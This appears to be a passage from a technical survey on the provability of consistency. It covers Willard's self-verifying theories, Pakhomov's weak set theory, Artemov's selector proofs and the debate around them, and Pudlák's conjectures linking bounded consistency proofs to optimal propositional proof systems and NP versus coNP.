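Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, builds such theories mainly from functions that do not grow, meaning their value never exceeds their largest input. These include subtraction, division (rounded down), roots and logarithms. The only growing functions are addition and doubling. Multiplication has no function symbol, but we can define it as a relation using division. For positive x and y, x·y = z holds exactly if z ÷ y = x and (z − 1) ÷ y < x. For example, 12 ÷ 4 is 3 and 11 ÷ 4 rounds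 down to 2, so 3·4 = 12. We can therefore state and check facts about products in the theory, but it has no axiom that any two numbers have a product.

The version based on PA has four groups of axioms. A universal sentence here is one that starts with "for every x" and has only bounded quantifiers after that.

1. Axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling make it possible to name any number n with about log n symbols.
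2. A finite list of true universal sentences is enough to prove every true sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded.
3. For each universal sentence Φ, there is an axiom "for every p, if p codes a PA-proof of Φ, then Φ".
4. A self-referring axiom states that no universal sentence and its negation both have proofs from groups 1 to 3 together with this axiom.

Group 3 gives the theory all of PA's universal theorems, because the theory can check the code of any particular PA-proof and then apply the axiom. For example, it proves that multiplication is commutative wherever products exist, and that every number is a sum of four squares. It also proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, since taking 0 = 1 for Φ gives an axiom equivalent to Con_PA. But it does not prove that every number has a square, a sentence whose existential quantifier cannot be bounded using addition.

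Willard proved that this theory is consistent if the axioms of PA are true, provided that group 4 refers to tableau proofs. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, so is Willard's theory. We therefore trust the theory for the same reason we already trusted PA, and the axiom in group 4 gives us no further reason. Willard says such axioms formalize an "almost instinctive form of faith" in a system's own consistency, which he grants is less than a proof.

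### Why the axiom is true

Willard's 2011 paper explains the consistency proof through a simplified case in which T has only true universal axioms and S is the sentence above. Willard argues by examining the smallest supposed contradiction.

1. Suppose T + S is inconsistent. Let q be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T + S, and suppose q has L binary digits.
2. S says that no number codes such a proof. Since q is the first exception, S is right about every number with at most L − 1 digits.
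3. The axioms of T are true of all numbers. So all the axioms used in q are true as long as we consider only numbers with at most L − 1 digits.
4. Suppose we also know that if a set of universal axioms is true of all numbers with at most J digits, any contradiction from it has a code of at least J + 2 digits. Taking J = L − 1, q must have at least L + 1 digits.
5. But q has L digits, so there is no such q.

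Step 4 is a condition on the theory and its method of proof, and most theories violate it. Roughly, it requires a proof to be longer than any number it can prove to exist. Willard illustrates this by comparing addition with multiplication. Starting from 2 and doubling 40 times gives 2^41, which has 42 binary digits. Even at two bits each, the 41 equations that define this number take 82 bits, so the description is longer than the number. Squaring 40 times instead takes the same number of equations but gives 2^(2^40), which has more than a trillion binary digits. A short proof can then refer to numbers far longer than itself, including numbers large enough to code proofs like it, so step 4 fails.

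### Where Gödel's argument stops

The same difference in growth blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which uses D3 to get from □B to □□B. Suppose x codes a proof of B. To prove □□B, the theory must prove that some number y codes a proof that x codes a proof of B. If y has twice as many digits as x, then y is about the size of x². With addition alone, the theory can prove that 2x, 3x or 1,000x exists, but these have only a fixed number of digits more than x. For any particular x, the theory can prove that a specific y codes such a proof, but D3 requires a single argument that covers every x, so the theory would have to prove that a number as large as x² always exists.

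A theory that loses D3 is still subject to Gödel's theorem if consistency covers ordinary Hilbert-style proofs, which use modus ponens. As long as every number has a successor, Gödel's argument still works on a suitably short cut, as Pudlák showed for Q. In 1994, Solovay told Willard that this holds for any theory that proves the basic facts about successor and the usual algebraic laws for addition and multiplication, treated as relations. Solovay never published the proof, but several logicians have published close variants.

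Tableau proofs avoid this because they have no modus ponens, which combines proofs of φ and φ → ψ into a proof of ψ with almost no extra length. The shortest tableau proof of ψ may be much longer than the other two proofs together, so a theory's reasoning about short tableau proofs cannot rely on combining them this way.

The table gives the resulting boundary for theories that prove the usual algebraic laws.

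| Proofs covered by the consistency statement | Operations that may be total | What makes Gödel's theorem apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert-style | none | total successor |
| tableau | successor and addition | total multiplication |
| tableau, with universal and existential sentences as lemmas | successor and addition | lemmas with one more alternation of quantifiers |
| tableau, with φ ∨ ¬φ as an axiom for every sentence φ | none | total successor |

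The last row is surprising because ordinary tableau proofs already prove φ ∨ ¬φ, the law of excluded middle. If the other axioms stay fixed, making it an axiom adds no theorems. But it shortens proofs, since we can now prove ψ from φ and φ → ψ by considering two cases. If φ is true, we use the proof of φ → ψ. If φ is false, we use the proof of φ to get a contradiction. The combined proof is again about as long as the two proofs together, as with modus ponens, and Willard's theory becomes inconsistent. Excluded middle doesn't cause this inconsistency if it is an axiom only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. Willard conjectured in 2020 that the same is true for universal sentences, but had not proved it.

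Proof length can also affect which form of its own consistency a theory proves. Leszek Kołodziejczyk pointed out to Willard that Herbrand proofs and tableau proofs can differ exponentially in length. Willard then found a theory that proves its own Herbrand consistency but not its tableau consistency. The theory proves that multiplication is total but does not have this as an axiom, and Herbrand and tableau proofs can use only axioms as intermediate steps.

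### A theory without a self-referring axiom

One might object that Willard's theories only assume what they are supposed to prove. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, calls them "not completely natural" because of their self-referring axioms. He gives a theory without such axioms that proves its own consistency, even with respect to Hilbert-style proofs.

Pakhomov's theory is about sets. One axiom says that sets with the same elements are equal, and a schema says that any definable part of a set is a set. Another axiom defines a function that gives, for each set, the lowest level of the usual hierarchy of sets that includes all its elements. Each level of the hierarchy consists of all the subsets of earlier levels. For each number n, there is also an axiom saying that n exists, where n is the set {0, ..., n − 1}. Although each number has its own axiom,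 the theory does not prove that every number has a successor.

Any finite list of these axioms is true in some finite collection of sets, because only finitely many numbers appear in the list. A proof p uses finitely many axioms, so they are all true in some finite model, and p cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov must still show that the theory can carry out this argument, even though the model may be as large as a tower of p twos. He first considers a version of the theory with additional kinds of objects for sets of sets, sets of those, and so on. He shows that this version proves a universal sentence about numbers if and only if IΔ0+exp proves that the sentence holds for all x for which a tower of x twos exists. For such numbers IΔ0+exp can construct the finite model, so this version proves its own consistency. He then adapts the result to the original theory.

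Pakhomov's theory therefore proves its own consistency with a real argument, instead of assuming it as an axiom. The tradeoff is that some sets in the theory may have no successor, and two sets may have no set of ordered pairs.

### Artemov's reading of consistency

Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, leaves PA as it is and changes the statement to be proved. In a nonstandard model, Con_PA also covers nonstandard codes, which don't encode actual derivations. Artemov argues that Con_PA is therefore stronger than the claim that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction, which is what David Hilbert wanted to prove in the 1920s.

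He proposes to express consistency by a scheme, with one sentence for each number n:

n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1.

PA proves each of these sentences, but Artemov also requires a selector proof, which consists of a primitive recursive function s and a single PA-proof that, for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of the sentence for x. Given a derivation, his function s computes a bound on the complexity of its formulas. It then uses the partial truth definition for that complexity, as in Pudlák's upper bound, to build a proof that 0 = 1 does not occur in the derivation.

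Artemov points out that mathematicians accept proofs of this form elsewhere. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. No single sentence of PA expresses this for all formulas. The textbook proof takes an arbitrary formula ψ and applies ordinary induction to "ψ holds of everything below x". This gives a method for constructing a PA-proof of the principle for each ψ, and PA can prove that the method works.

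The result does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA still cannot prove that no x codes a contradiction. PA proves only that, for every x, it is provable that x does not code a contradiction. For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not code a contradiction by computing s(n) and using the reflection principle for that one proof.

Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) studies selector proofs as a technical tool and includes a lemma that identifies which ones Gödel's theorem rules out. Suppose all the proofs s(n) use axioms from a single finite fragment of PA. Since PA proves reflection for each of its finite fragments, it would then prove that no x codes a contradiction. That statement is Con_PA, which PA cannot prove by Gödel's theorem. A selector proof of PA's consistency must therefore use more and more induction axioms as the derivations become more complicated. *Non-Compact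 Proofs* calls such proofs non-compact.

### The dispute

Artemov's paper set off a long discussion on the FOM list in 2019. Timothy Chow objected in *Provability of Consistency* to counting a scheme as proved once each of its instances has a proof. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone proved it by any means, however strong, each instance would have an elementary proof by calculation, so by this standard the conjecture would have an elementary proof too. Requiring a selector proof answers this objection, because PA must also verify the method that produces the proofs of the instances, and the truth of Goldbach's conjecture does not guarantee that PA can do so.

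Freund raised a different objection in the same discussion. He takes Hilbert's program to be mainly about reflection for universal sentences. Con_PA implies such reflection, but PA cannot derive it from Artemov's scheme. A counterexample to a universal theorem might be nonstandard, and the scheme does not cover the nonstandard proofs that would refute the theorem. Freund added that Hilbert wanted to justify PA in a much weaker theory, and Gödel's theorem still rules that out in the usual cases. If T is weaker than PA, PA typically proves the universal sentence Con_T while T does not, whatever we take Con_T to mean.

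Artemov replied that Freund's points were "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant". Hilbert formulated his program before anyone had translated statements about proofs into arithmetic, so in Artemov's view neither Con_PA nor reflection can have been the original goal. The historical point is reasonable, but it does not supply what Freund says is missing, because someone who wants to rely on PA's universal theorems needs reflection regardless of Hilbert's original goal.

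Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, showed how weak the formal part of the result is. A modest fragment of PA proves the statement "for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1" for every theory T that contains Q, even for PA + (0 = 1). If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code such a proof. If T is consistent, no n codes such a proof, and T proves this for each n. Artemov objected that this was not his proposal, and that his paper had explicitly rejected the statement as a way to express consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's proof is just an informal proof of the informal version of the same statement.

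One difference is that Artemov requires an explicit function. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he notes that a PA-proof of "for every x, F(x) is provable" guarantees actual proofs of the instances only if PA's existential theorems are true. With a function s, we can compute s(n) and check that it proves F(n). But Heck's argument also gives such a function. If n codes a contradiction, the function derives the required sentence from it. Otherwise, it writes out a direct check. Artemov discussed this function in 2019 and does not accept it as a proof of consistency, because it would give the required answer even for an inconsistent theory. His own function would not work for PA + (0 = 1), because the axiom 0 = 1 fails the truth definition.

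To exclude the trivial function, one therefore has to judge informally whether a selector proof expresses a genuine argument for consistency. Artemov accepts this and replies that logicians already make such a judgment when they choose Con_PA over Rosser's version. The comparison is fair, but it means that the evidence for PA's consistency comes from the informal argument about truth, and that the formal proof only shows which principles the argument uses.

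Slides titled *serial discussion* present the objection as a dilemma. If we stay within standard PA, the selector proof establishes only that each s(n) codes a certain proof, and concluding that no n codes a contradiction requires reflection, which PA lacks. If we instead count selector proofs of schemes as proofs in PA, we have changed what PA is. Artemov answers that selector proofs add no new theorems, since each instance already has an ordinary proof. That is true, but the disagreement is about the step from all the instances to the general claim.

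The two sides still largely disagree. Artemov's 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, calls the view that no theory can prove its own consistency "dead as a foundational barrier" and claims that this removes a supposed logical obstacle to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. The practical gain seems small, because a program can check that a given derivation does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. PA still cannot prove the single sentence that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, which also covers derivations the program has not found yet.

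### Proof length and stronger theories

Freund also compared Artemov's construction with Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs of PA's bounded consistency, which use the same truth definitions. Pudlák's result is stronger for any particular n, because Con_PA(n) covers all of the exponentially many derivations of up to n symbols. Each of Artemov's sentences is about a single derivation, and a direct check of that derivation is already short. Artemov adds the interpretation of a uniform method as a proof of consistency, whereas Pudlák measured the length of the proofs.

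Artemov's method also does not extend to much stronger theories. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con_PA. This theory is inconsistent exactly if PA proves □⊥, the sentence that PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proved that, for every x, it is provable that x does not code a proof of □⊥. Then PA could also prove the following. If some x does code a proof of □⊥, it is provable that x does, because PA can check x. PA then proves a contradiction, which is what □⊥ states. PA therefore proves □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves □⊥. This is impossible if PA's axioms are true, because PA is then consistent and □⊥ is false.

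The method does work for some proper extensions of PA. Freund, Pakhomov and Gadsby found that PA has selector proofs of the consistency of the theory obtained by adding PA's slow consistency to PA. Slow consistency is a weaker form of the consistency statement that limits the use of complicated induction axioms. *Properties of Selector Proofs* extends this result to theories formed by repeatedly adding slow consistency statements. Harald Grobner showed in 2026 that the original construction also works for ZF and for other theories that uniformly prove the consistency of their finite fragments.

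If PA + Con_PA is consistent, PA still proves each bounded consistency sentence for it by checking all proofs up to the given length. Freund pointed out that Pudlák expects such proofs to be longer than any polynomial in that length once the theory whose consistency is being proved is strong enough.

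## Can one theory give short consistency proofs for all others?

PA, ZF and many other theories have polynomial-length proofs of their own bounded consistency. In his 1984 Logic Colloquium paper, Pudlák conjectured that no theory has such proofs for every other theory:

For every theory S there is a theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).

Pudlák calls this conjecture CON^N. The theories here are consistent, contain S^1_2 and have axioms that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognize.

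If the conjecture is false, there is a single theory S with polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of every consistent theory T, though the polynomial may depend on T. Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, point out that this could matter for Hilbert's program. If S were a fragment of PA and the polynomials were small, someone who trusted only S could confirm that ZF has no contradiction of any practical length. They conjecture that this is impossible.

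### Which statement is the finite Gödel theorem?

The consequence of Gödel's theorem that Pudlák considers important is that no theory proves the consistency of all the others. CON^N is the same statement with "proves" replaced by "proves in polynomial length", so he would call it the finite Gödel theorem if someone proved it. With no limit on length, S's own consistency is an example of what S cannot prove. Under a polynomial limit, it may no longer be an example, so one has to look for a different theory T.

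There is also a good case for giving the name to Friedman's bound, which has a proof and implies Gödel's theorem itself. CON^N implies only the consequence, because an S-proof of Con_T would give S-proofs of Con_T(n) with about log n symbols. But CON^N is closer to how people use Gödel's theorem against Hilbert's program.

### Proof systems for tautologies

Most of the evidence about CON^N comes from a question about propositional logic. A tautology is a propositional formula that is true for all truth values of its variables, such as p ∨ ¬p. A truth table can verify any tautology, but it has 2^k rows for k variables. Whether every tautology has a much shorter proof depends on what counts as a proof.

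In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as a polynomial-time computable function P whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. If P(w) = t, then w is a P-proof of t. Proofs are therefore easy to check, every tautology has one, and no other formula does. The definition is very general. It covers Frege systems, which are textbook calculi with finitely many axiom schemas and modus ponens. It also covers ZF, if a proof of t is taken to be a ZF-proof of the sentence "t is a tautology".

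A set is in NP if each of its members has a certificate of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. A set is in coNP if its complement is in NP. The set of tautologies, TAUT, is in coNP because an assignment that makes a formula false certifies that the formula is not a tautology. TAUT is coNP-complete, meaning that every other set in coNP reduces to it by a polynomial-time translation. Cook and Reckhow's theorem, as Pudlak states it, is that some propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP.

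If such a system exists, its proofs are certificates for TAUT, so TAUT is in NP. Every other set in coNP is then in NP too, which gives NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, tautologies have certificates of polynomial length, which we can use as proofs.

Even if no system has short proofs of all tautologies, there may be a best one. A system P is optimal if for every system Q there is a polynomial p such that any tautology with a Q-proof of m symbols has a P-proof of at most p(m) symbols. An optimal system might still need exponentially long proofs for some tautologies. Egidy (2026) explains in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* that if an optimal system exists, one could prove NP ≠ coNP by showing that this one system lacks short proofs of some tautologies, instead of considering every possible system.

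### Writing Con_T(n) as a tautology

Krajíček and Pudlák turn Con_T(n) into a propositional formula, written here as τ_T(n). The variables p_1, ..., p_n stand for the bits of a supposed T-proof. Checking whether these bits code a proof of a contradiction takes time polynomial in n, so a Boolean circuit with polynomially many gates can do it.

Writing out the circuit directly as a formula could make it exponentially longer, since one gate's output may feed into many others. Instead, each gate gets a variable of its own. If a gate computes "p_1 and p_2", for example, its variable q comes with the condition q ↔ (p_1 ∧ p_2). The formula τ_T(n) is then

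if all the gate conditions hold, the circuit's output is "not a proof of a contradiction".

The formula τ_T(n) is a tautology exactly if Con_T(n) is true. If the circuit had n² gates, τ_T(1,000) would have 1,001,000 variables and perhaps tens of millions of symbols, but its truth table would have 2^1,001,000 rows.

Unlike Con_T(n), τ_T(n) has to spell out the whole check, so a proof of length polynomial in n is also polynomial in the length of τ_T(n). A suitable weak theory can also prove, in polynomial length, that Con_T(n) holds if and only if τ_T(n) is a tautology.

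### The 1989 equivalence

For theories with finitely many axioms, Krajíček and Pudlák proved that CON^N is true if and only if there is no optimal propositional proof system. They did this by translating proof systems into theories and vice versa.

Suppose that P is an optimal system. Let S be a weak base theory with the extra axiom that P is sound, that is, that every formula with a P-proof is a tautology. For any consistent theory T, S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n):

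1. Let Q be an ordinary proof system that also accepts a string of n zeros as a proof of τ_T(n), for every n. Since T is consistent, every τ_T(n) is a tautology, so Q is a proof system.
2. P is optimal, so τ_T(n) has a P-proof of length polynomial in n.
3. S verifies this P-proof and uses its extra axiom to conclude that τ_T(n) is a tautology.
4. S derives Con_T(n).

Nobody needs to know that T is consistent for this to work. If T is consistent, Q exists, and an optimal system must have short proofs of the same tautologies.

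For the converse, suppose that S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T. Let P be the system in which a proof of t is an S-proof of "t is a tautology". P is sound because, if some assignment made t false, S could check that assignment and refute "t is a tautology". To show that P is optimal, take any other system Q and any tautology t with a Q-proof of m symbols.

1. Let T be the base theory together with the axiom that Q is sound. This axiom is true, so T is consistent.
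2. T can verify the Q-proof and conclude that t is a tautology. S can prove, in length polynomial in m, that T has such a proof.
3. S also proves that if some assignment makes t false, T has a short proof that t is not a tautology, since T can check that assignment.
4. S therefore proves that if t is not a tautology, T has a contradiction of at most r(m) symbols, for some polynomial r.
5. By assumption, S has a polynomial-length proof of Con_T(r(m)). Combining it with step 4 gives an S-proof that t is a tautology, which is a P-proof of t. Its length is polynomial in m.

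Steps 3 to 5 are a bounded version of the argument that Con_T implies reflection for universal sentences.

The translation gives powerful proof systems even for weak theories. S^1_2 proves that Frege systems are sound, even with an added rule for substituting formulas for variables. The system built from S^1_2 therefore has proofs at most polynomially longer than those of any ordinary propositional calculus. Krajíček and Pudlák could not prove that it is strictly stronger, but they had some evidence that it is. The soundness of the system built from a theory implies that the theory is consistent, and by the Wilkie–Paris theorem even IΔ0+exp does not prove the consistency of Q.

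### Finding the proofs

Short proofs may exist even if nobody can find them efficiently. A system P is p-optimal if, for every system Q, a polynomial-time algorithm translates Q-proofs into P-proofs of the same formulas. The weaker conjecture, called CON (without the N), is that no p-optimal system exists. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that CON is equivalent to the claim that for every theory S there is a theory T such that no algorithm constructs S-proofs of Con_T(n) in time polynomial in n.

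CON is also equivalent to the claim that every algorithm for recognizing tautologies is more than polynomially slower than some other such algorithm on some tautologies. To prove this, Krajíček and Pudlák assume that there is a theory S such that, for every consistent theory T, one can construct proofs of Con_T(n) in S in polynomial time. They then show how to build an algorithm that is nearly as fast as any other.

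Given a formula t, their algorithm runs many programs in parallel. It accepts t once some program i has accepted t and some program has produced an S-proof that a theory T_i has no contradiction up to a certain length. T_i is the base theory plus the axiom that program i accepts only tautologies. If t were not a tautology, T_i would have a short contradiction, because T_i could prove both that program i accepts t and that some assignment makes t false. The algorithm can therefore rely on program i's answer about t without a proof that program i is always right. It also runs a slow exhaustive search alongside these programs, so it always gives an answer.

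### Why a proof of CON^N would be hard to find

If NP = coNP, then by Cook and Reckhow's theorem some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. Such a system is optimal, since no other system's proofs can be more than polynomially shorter. CON^N therefore implies NP ≠ coNP. Since the complement of every set in P is also in P, this in turn implies P ≠ NP, which no one has yet proved.

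CON^N also implies NE ≠ coNE, which is at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP. NE is the class of sets with certificates of length at most 2^(ck), for some constant c, where k is the length of the input. The input for the question whether Con_T(n) is true consists only of the axioms of T and the binary digits of n, so a certificate that T has a contradiction of length n is exponentially long compared with the input. If NE = coNE, every true sentence Con_T(n) would also have a certificate, and for a fixed T its length would be polynomial in n. A theory with an axiom stating that these certificates are reliable would then have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T, contradicting CON^N. Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán later proved the same result for doubly exponential time.

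No one has shown that NP ≠ coNP implies CON^N. Even if every proof system needs long proofs for some tautologies, one system may still be optimal.

### Finite reflection

Pudlák's 2017 paper introduces a conjecture about reflection that lies between CON^N and NP ≠ coNP. It concerns existential statements whose witnesses have polynomial length and take polynomial time to check, such as "the number x has a proper factor". For a theory T, let RFN_T(n) be the sentence that every such statement with a T-proof of at most n bits is true, where n also limits the size of the statement's description, input and witness. One sentence can cover all these statements because a single formula can define truth for them.

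The finite reflection conjecture, RFN_1^N, is that for every S there is a T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of RFN_T(n).

CON^N implies this conjecture because reflection implies consistency here too, so short S-proofs of RFN_T(n) would lead to short S-proofs of Con_T(n).

To see that RFN_1^N implies NP ≠ coNP, suppose that NP = coNP. Each true sentence RFN_T(n) then has a certificate of length polynomial in n. We can form a theory S by taking all these true sentences as axioms, but we also need to be able to recognize the axioms in polynomial time. Pudlák does this by adding a useless alternative to each sentence φ:

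φ ∨ (0 = 1 ∧ 1 = 0 ∧ 0 = 1 ∧ ...).

The expression in brackets is false, so φ follows at once. The order of the equations 0 = 1 and 1 = 0 can encode any string of bits, and here it encodes the certificate for φ. S then has polynomial-length proofs of RFN_T(n) for every T for which these sentences are true, so RFN_1^N is false.

The table shows the conjectures about proof length next to the corresponding ones about finding proofs. Each statement implies the one below it and the one to its right.

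| About the length of proofs | About finding proofs in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| CON^N: no optimal proof system exists | CON: no p-optimal proof system exists |
| RFN_1^N: for every S, some T has no short S-proofs of RFN_T(n) | RFN_1: for every S, some T has no S-proofs of RFN_T(n) that one can construct in polynomial time |
| NP ≠ coNP | P ≠ NP |

Pudlák introduced the reflection conjectures to connect CON with a conjecture about search problems that always have a solution. One such problem is to find a proper factor of a number or recognize that it is prime. The conjecture is that there is no problem of this kind to which all the others reduce in polynomial time. Nobody has derived either CON or this conjecture from the other, but each implies RFN_1. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) lists RFN_1 as a consequence of two conjectures about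 p-optimal systems, one for tautologies and one for satisfiable formulas.

### Progress up to 2026

No one has proved or refuted CON^N. Pudlák believes it partly because there is no limit to the strength of theories, and he expects the proof systems built from them to have no limit either. He also points out that known proof systems usually become stronger when they allow a larger class of formulas, and researchers have proved this for some weak systems. But he accepts that there is no formal evidence for the conjecture. The speed-up theorems for stronger theories do not help much, because they allow enormous differences in length. Every tautology has a proof of at most exponential length, so the differences needed for CON^N have to appear within that range.

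Messner proved in 1999 that some sets other than TAUT have no optimal proof system. His theorem covers every set to which all of coNE reduces in polynomial time. It doesn't cover TAUT, which is in coNP and therefore too easy. Every nonempty set in NP has an optimal system, with certificates as proofs, but no one has found a set outside NP that has one.

Cook and Krajíček showed in 2007 that an optimal proof system for TAUT exists if it receives one extra bit of information for each length of proof. In Egidy's description, a proof names a program and an input of length n, and the extra bit indicates whether the program outputs only tautologies on inputs of that length. If it does, the system runs the program and accepts its output.

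Other recent work rules out one way of settling the question. Many arguments in complexity theory still hold if programs can consult an oracle, which instantly answers whether a string belongs to some fixed set. Krajíček and Pudlák constructed an oracle relative to which CON^N is true, but the conjecture is false relative to any oracle that makes NP = coNP. An argument that holds for every oracle therefore cannot decide it.

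CON^N might still follow from a widely believed assumption, such as that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite, but a proof from that assumption would need an argument that doesn't work for every oracle. In 2025 Egidy and Christian Glaßer found an oracle relative to which the hierarchy is infinite and TAUT has no optimal system. In February 2026, Egidy found another relative to which the hierarchy is infinite but TAUT has a p-optimal system. This second oracle contains, in a hidden form, the extra bits from Cook and Krajíček's construction. Because an infinite hierarchy implies NP ≠ coNP, a proof of CON^N from NP ≠ coNP would also need an argument that doesn't work for every oracle.

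CON^N follows from the stronger conjecture that no disjoint pair of NP sets is universal, where a pair is universal if every other such pair reduces to it in polynomial time. Alexander Razborov associated a disjoint pair of NP sets with every proof system P. One set consists of the pairs (t, m) for which t has a P-proof of at most m symbols, and the other consists of those for which some assignment makes t false. If P is optimal, these two sets form a universal pair. Relative to some oracles, however, a universal pair exists even though no optimal proof system does.

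*A proof complexity conjecture and the Incompleteness theorem* (2023) takes a different route from incompleteness to NP ≠ coNP. A function that maps strings of n bits to strings of n + 1 bits misses at least half of the longer strings. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time function of this kind has an output in every infinite set in NP. The strings it misses form an infinite set in coNP, which then could not be in NP, so the conjecture would imply NP ≠ coNP. The paper constructs a candidate function from any suitable theory T and uses it to give a new proof of a version of Gödel's first theorem. It is not known whether the function has the conjectured property.

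Even if CON^N is true, there may be no general method for finding T from S. In 1989, Krajíček and Pudlák asked for a construction that turns S into a theory whose bounded consistency is hard to prove in S, and suggested adding Con_S to S. The corresponding construction for proof systems is a recursive jump operator, an algorithm that turns any system into one with much shorter proofs of some tautologies. In 2024, Erfan Khaniki asked whether such an algorithm must exist if there is no optimal system.

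Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, constructs an oracle relative to which there is neither an optimal proof system nor a recursive jump operator. The construction rules out each candidate algorithm J with a self-referential proof system W, which computes J(W), the supposedly stronger system, and uses information in the oracle to imitate it. Proving that CON^N yields a general method would therefore require an argument that does not work for every oracle. But Egidy also proves that a recursive jump operator exists for essentially all the sets known to lack optimal proof systems.

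## How much stronger must a theory be before its consistency is hard to prove?

CON^N does not specify which theory T is hard for a given S. A sharper conjecture, which Pudlák calls CON^N+, is that every T that proves the consistency of S is hard:

If T proves Con_S, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).

The simplest test case is S + Con_S, which Pudlák asked about in his 1984 Logic Colloquium paper. For PA, the conjecture is that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA + Con_PA. CON^N+ implies CON^N, since adding the true sentence Con_S to S^1_2 always gives a consistent T that proves Con_S. Proving CON^N+ would therefore also prove NP ≠ coNP. Freund (2018) called the question "wide open" in *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a post to the FOM list.

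Such a lower bound would also apply to S-proofs that T has no short proof of ψ, for any sentence ψ that T does not prove. A T-proof of a contradiction becomes a T-proof of ψ in a few more steps, so a short S-proof that T has no short proof of ψ would yield a short S-proof that T has no short proof of a contradiction. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) draws attention to this generalization.

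### Short proofs pass along a chain

Pudlák's argument for choosing Con_S as the threshold uses a lemma about three theories. If R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), then R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). R proves Con_T(n) as follows.

1. Suppose T has a contradiction of at most n symbols.
2. S can verify this contradiction, and so prove ¬Con_T(n), in polynomially many symbols.
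3. S also has a polynomial-length proof of Con_T(n), which R can write out and check. S therefore has a contradiction of at most m symbols, for some m polynomial in n.
4. R has a polynomial-length proof of Con_S(m), so there is no such contradiction.

Suppose every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con_T. Then PA would have such proofs for PA + Con_PA, PA + Con_PA would have them for the theory formed by adding its own consistency statement, and so on. By the lemma, PA would have polynomial-length proofs for every finite stage. If each stage squared the length, ten stages would give proofs of length n^1024, which is still polynomial. Since the assumption would make every finite stage easy for PA, it is less plausible that the first stage is easy for every theory, though it could still be easy for some.

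*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that any short T-proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con_T would have to differ from Pudlák's short T-proofs of Con_T(n). S^1_2 can prove that Pudlák's construction works for every n. If T + Con_T could prove the same of some method for constructing T-proofs of its own bounded consistency, it would prove its own consistency, because Con_T implies that T's universal theorems are true. If T + Con_T is consistent, it therefore cannot verify any such method, even one that works.

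### Hrubeš's theorem

Some proper extensions of S have bounded consistency that is easy for S to prove, even though adding any unprovable axiom to S shortens some proofs enormously. This follows from a theorem of Pavel Hrubeš that Pudlák included in his 2017 paper. Let S be a sequential theory with finitely many axioms, and let T be any theory that contains S, however strong. Then there is a true universal sentence φ that T does not prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S + φ.

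Like Rosser's predicate, φ compares two kinds of proof. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence φ that is equivalent to

for every T-proof of φ, with k bits, there is an S-proof of ¬φ with at most 2^k bits.

If T had a k-bit proof of φ, every possible S-proof of at most 2^k bits could be checked within T. If one of them proved ¬φ, T would prove ¬φ too, because it contains S. If none did, T would refute φ. T would be inconsistent in both cases, so it does not prove φ. φ is therefore vacuously true, since it concerns only T-proofs of φ and there are none.

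A contradiction in S + φ amounts to an S-proof of ¬φ. So, apart from a small change in n, the bounded consistency of S + φ is the claim that S has no proof of ¬φ with at most n bits. S can prove this in polynomial length:

1. S checks every number of k bits with 2^k < n, and confirms that none codes a T-proof of φ. There are fewer than n such numbers. For n = 10^12, they have at most 39 bits.
2. Suppose S has a proof of ¬φ with at most n bits. By step 1, every T-proof of φ has k bits for some k with 2^k ≥ n, so this proof of ¬φ is short enough to satisfy φ's condition. Hence S has a polynomial-length proof of □_n ¬φ → φ.
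3. If a proof of ¬φ with at most n bits exists, S can verify that it does in polynomially many bits. Together with step 2, this gives a polynomial-length S-proof of φ.
4. S then proves both φ and ¬φ, so it has a contradiction of at most m bits, where m is polynomial in n.
5. By Pudlák's upper bound, S has a polynomial-length proof of Con_S(m), which rules this out.

The exponential 2^k keeps the check in step 1 short. Rosser's original comparison requires the second proof to have a smaller code than the first, so S would have to check every candidate of up to n bits, and there are exponentially many of them.

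Hrubeš's theorem does not refute CON^N+, because S + φ does not prove Con_S. We argue in S + φ. If S proves ¬φ, then by φ the shortest such proof has at most 2^k bits for every k-bit T-proof of φ. S can prove this by the same kind of check as in step 1, so it proves φ as well as ¬φ. S + φ therefore proves that if S is consistent, then so is S + φ. If S + φ also proved Con_S, it would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

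### Slow consistency

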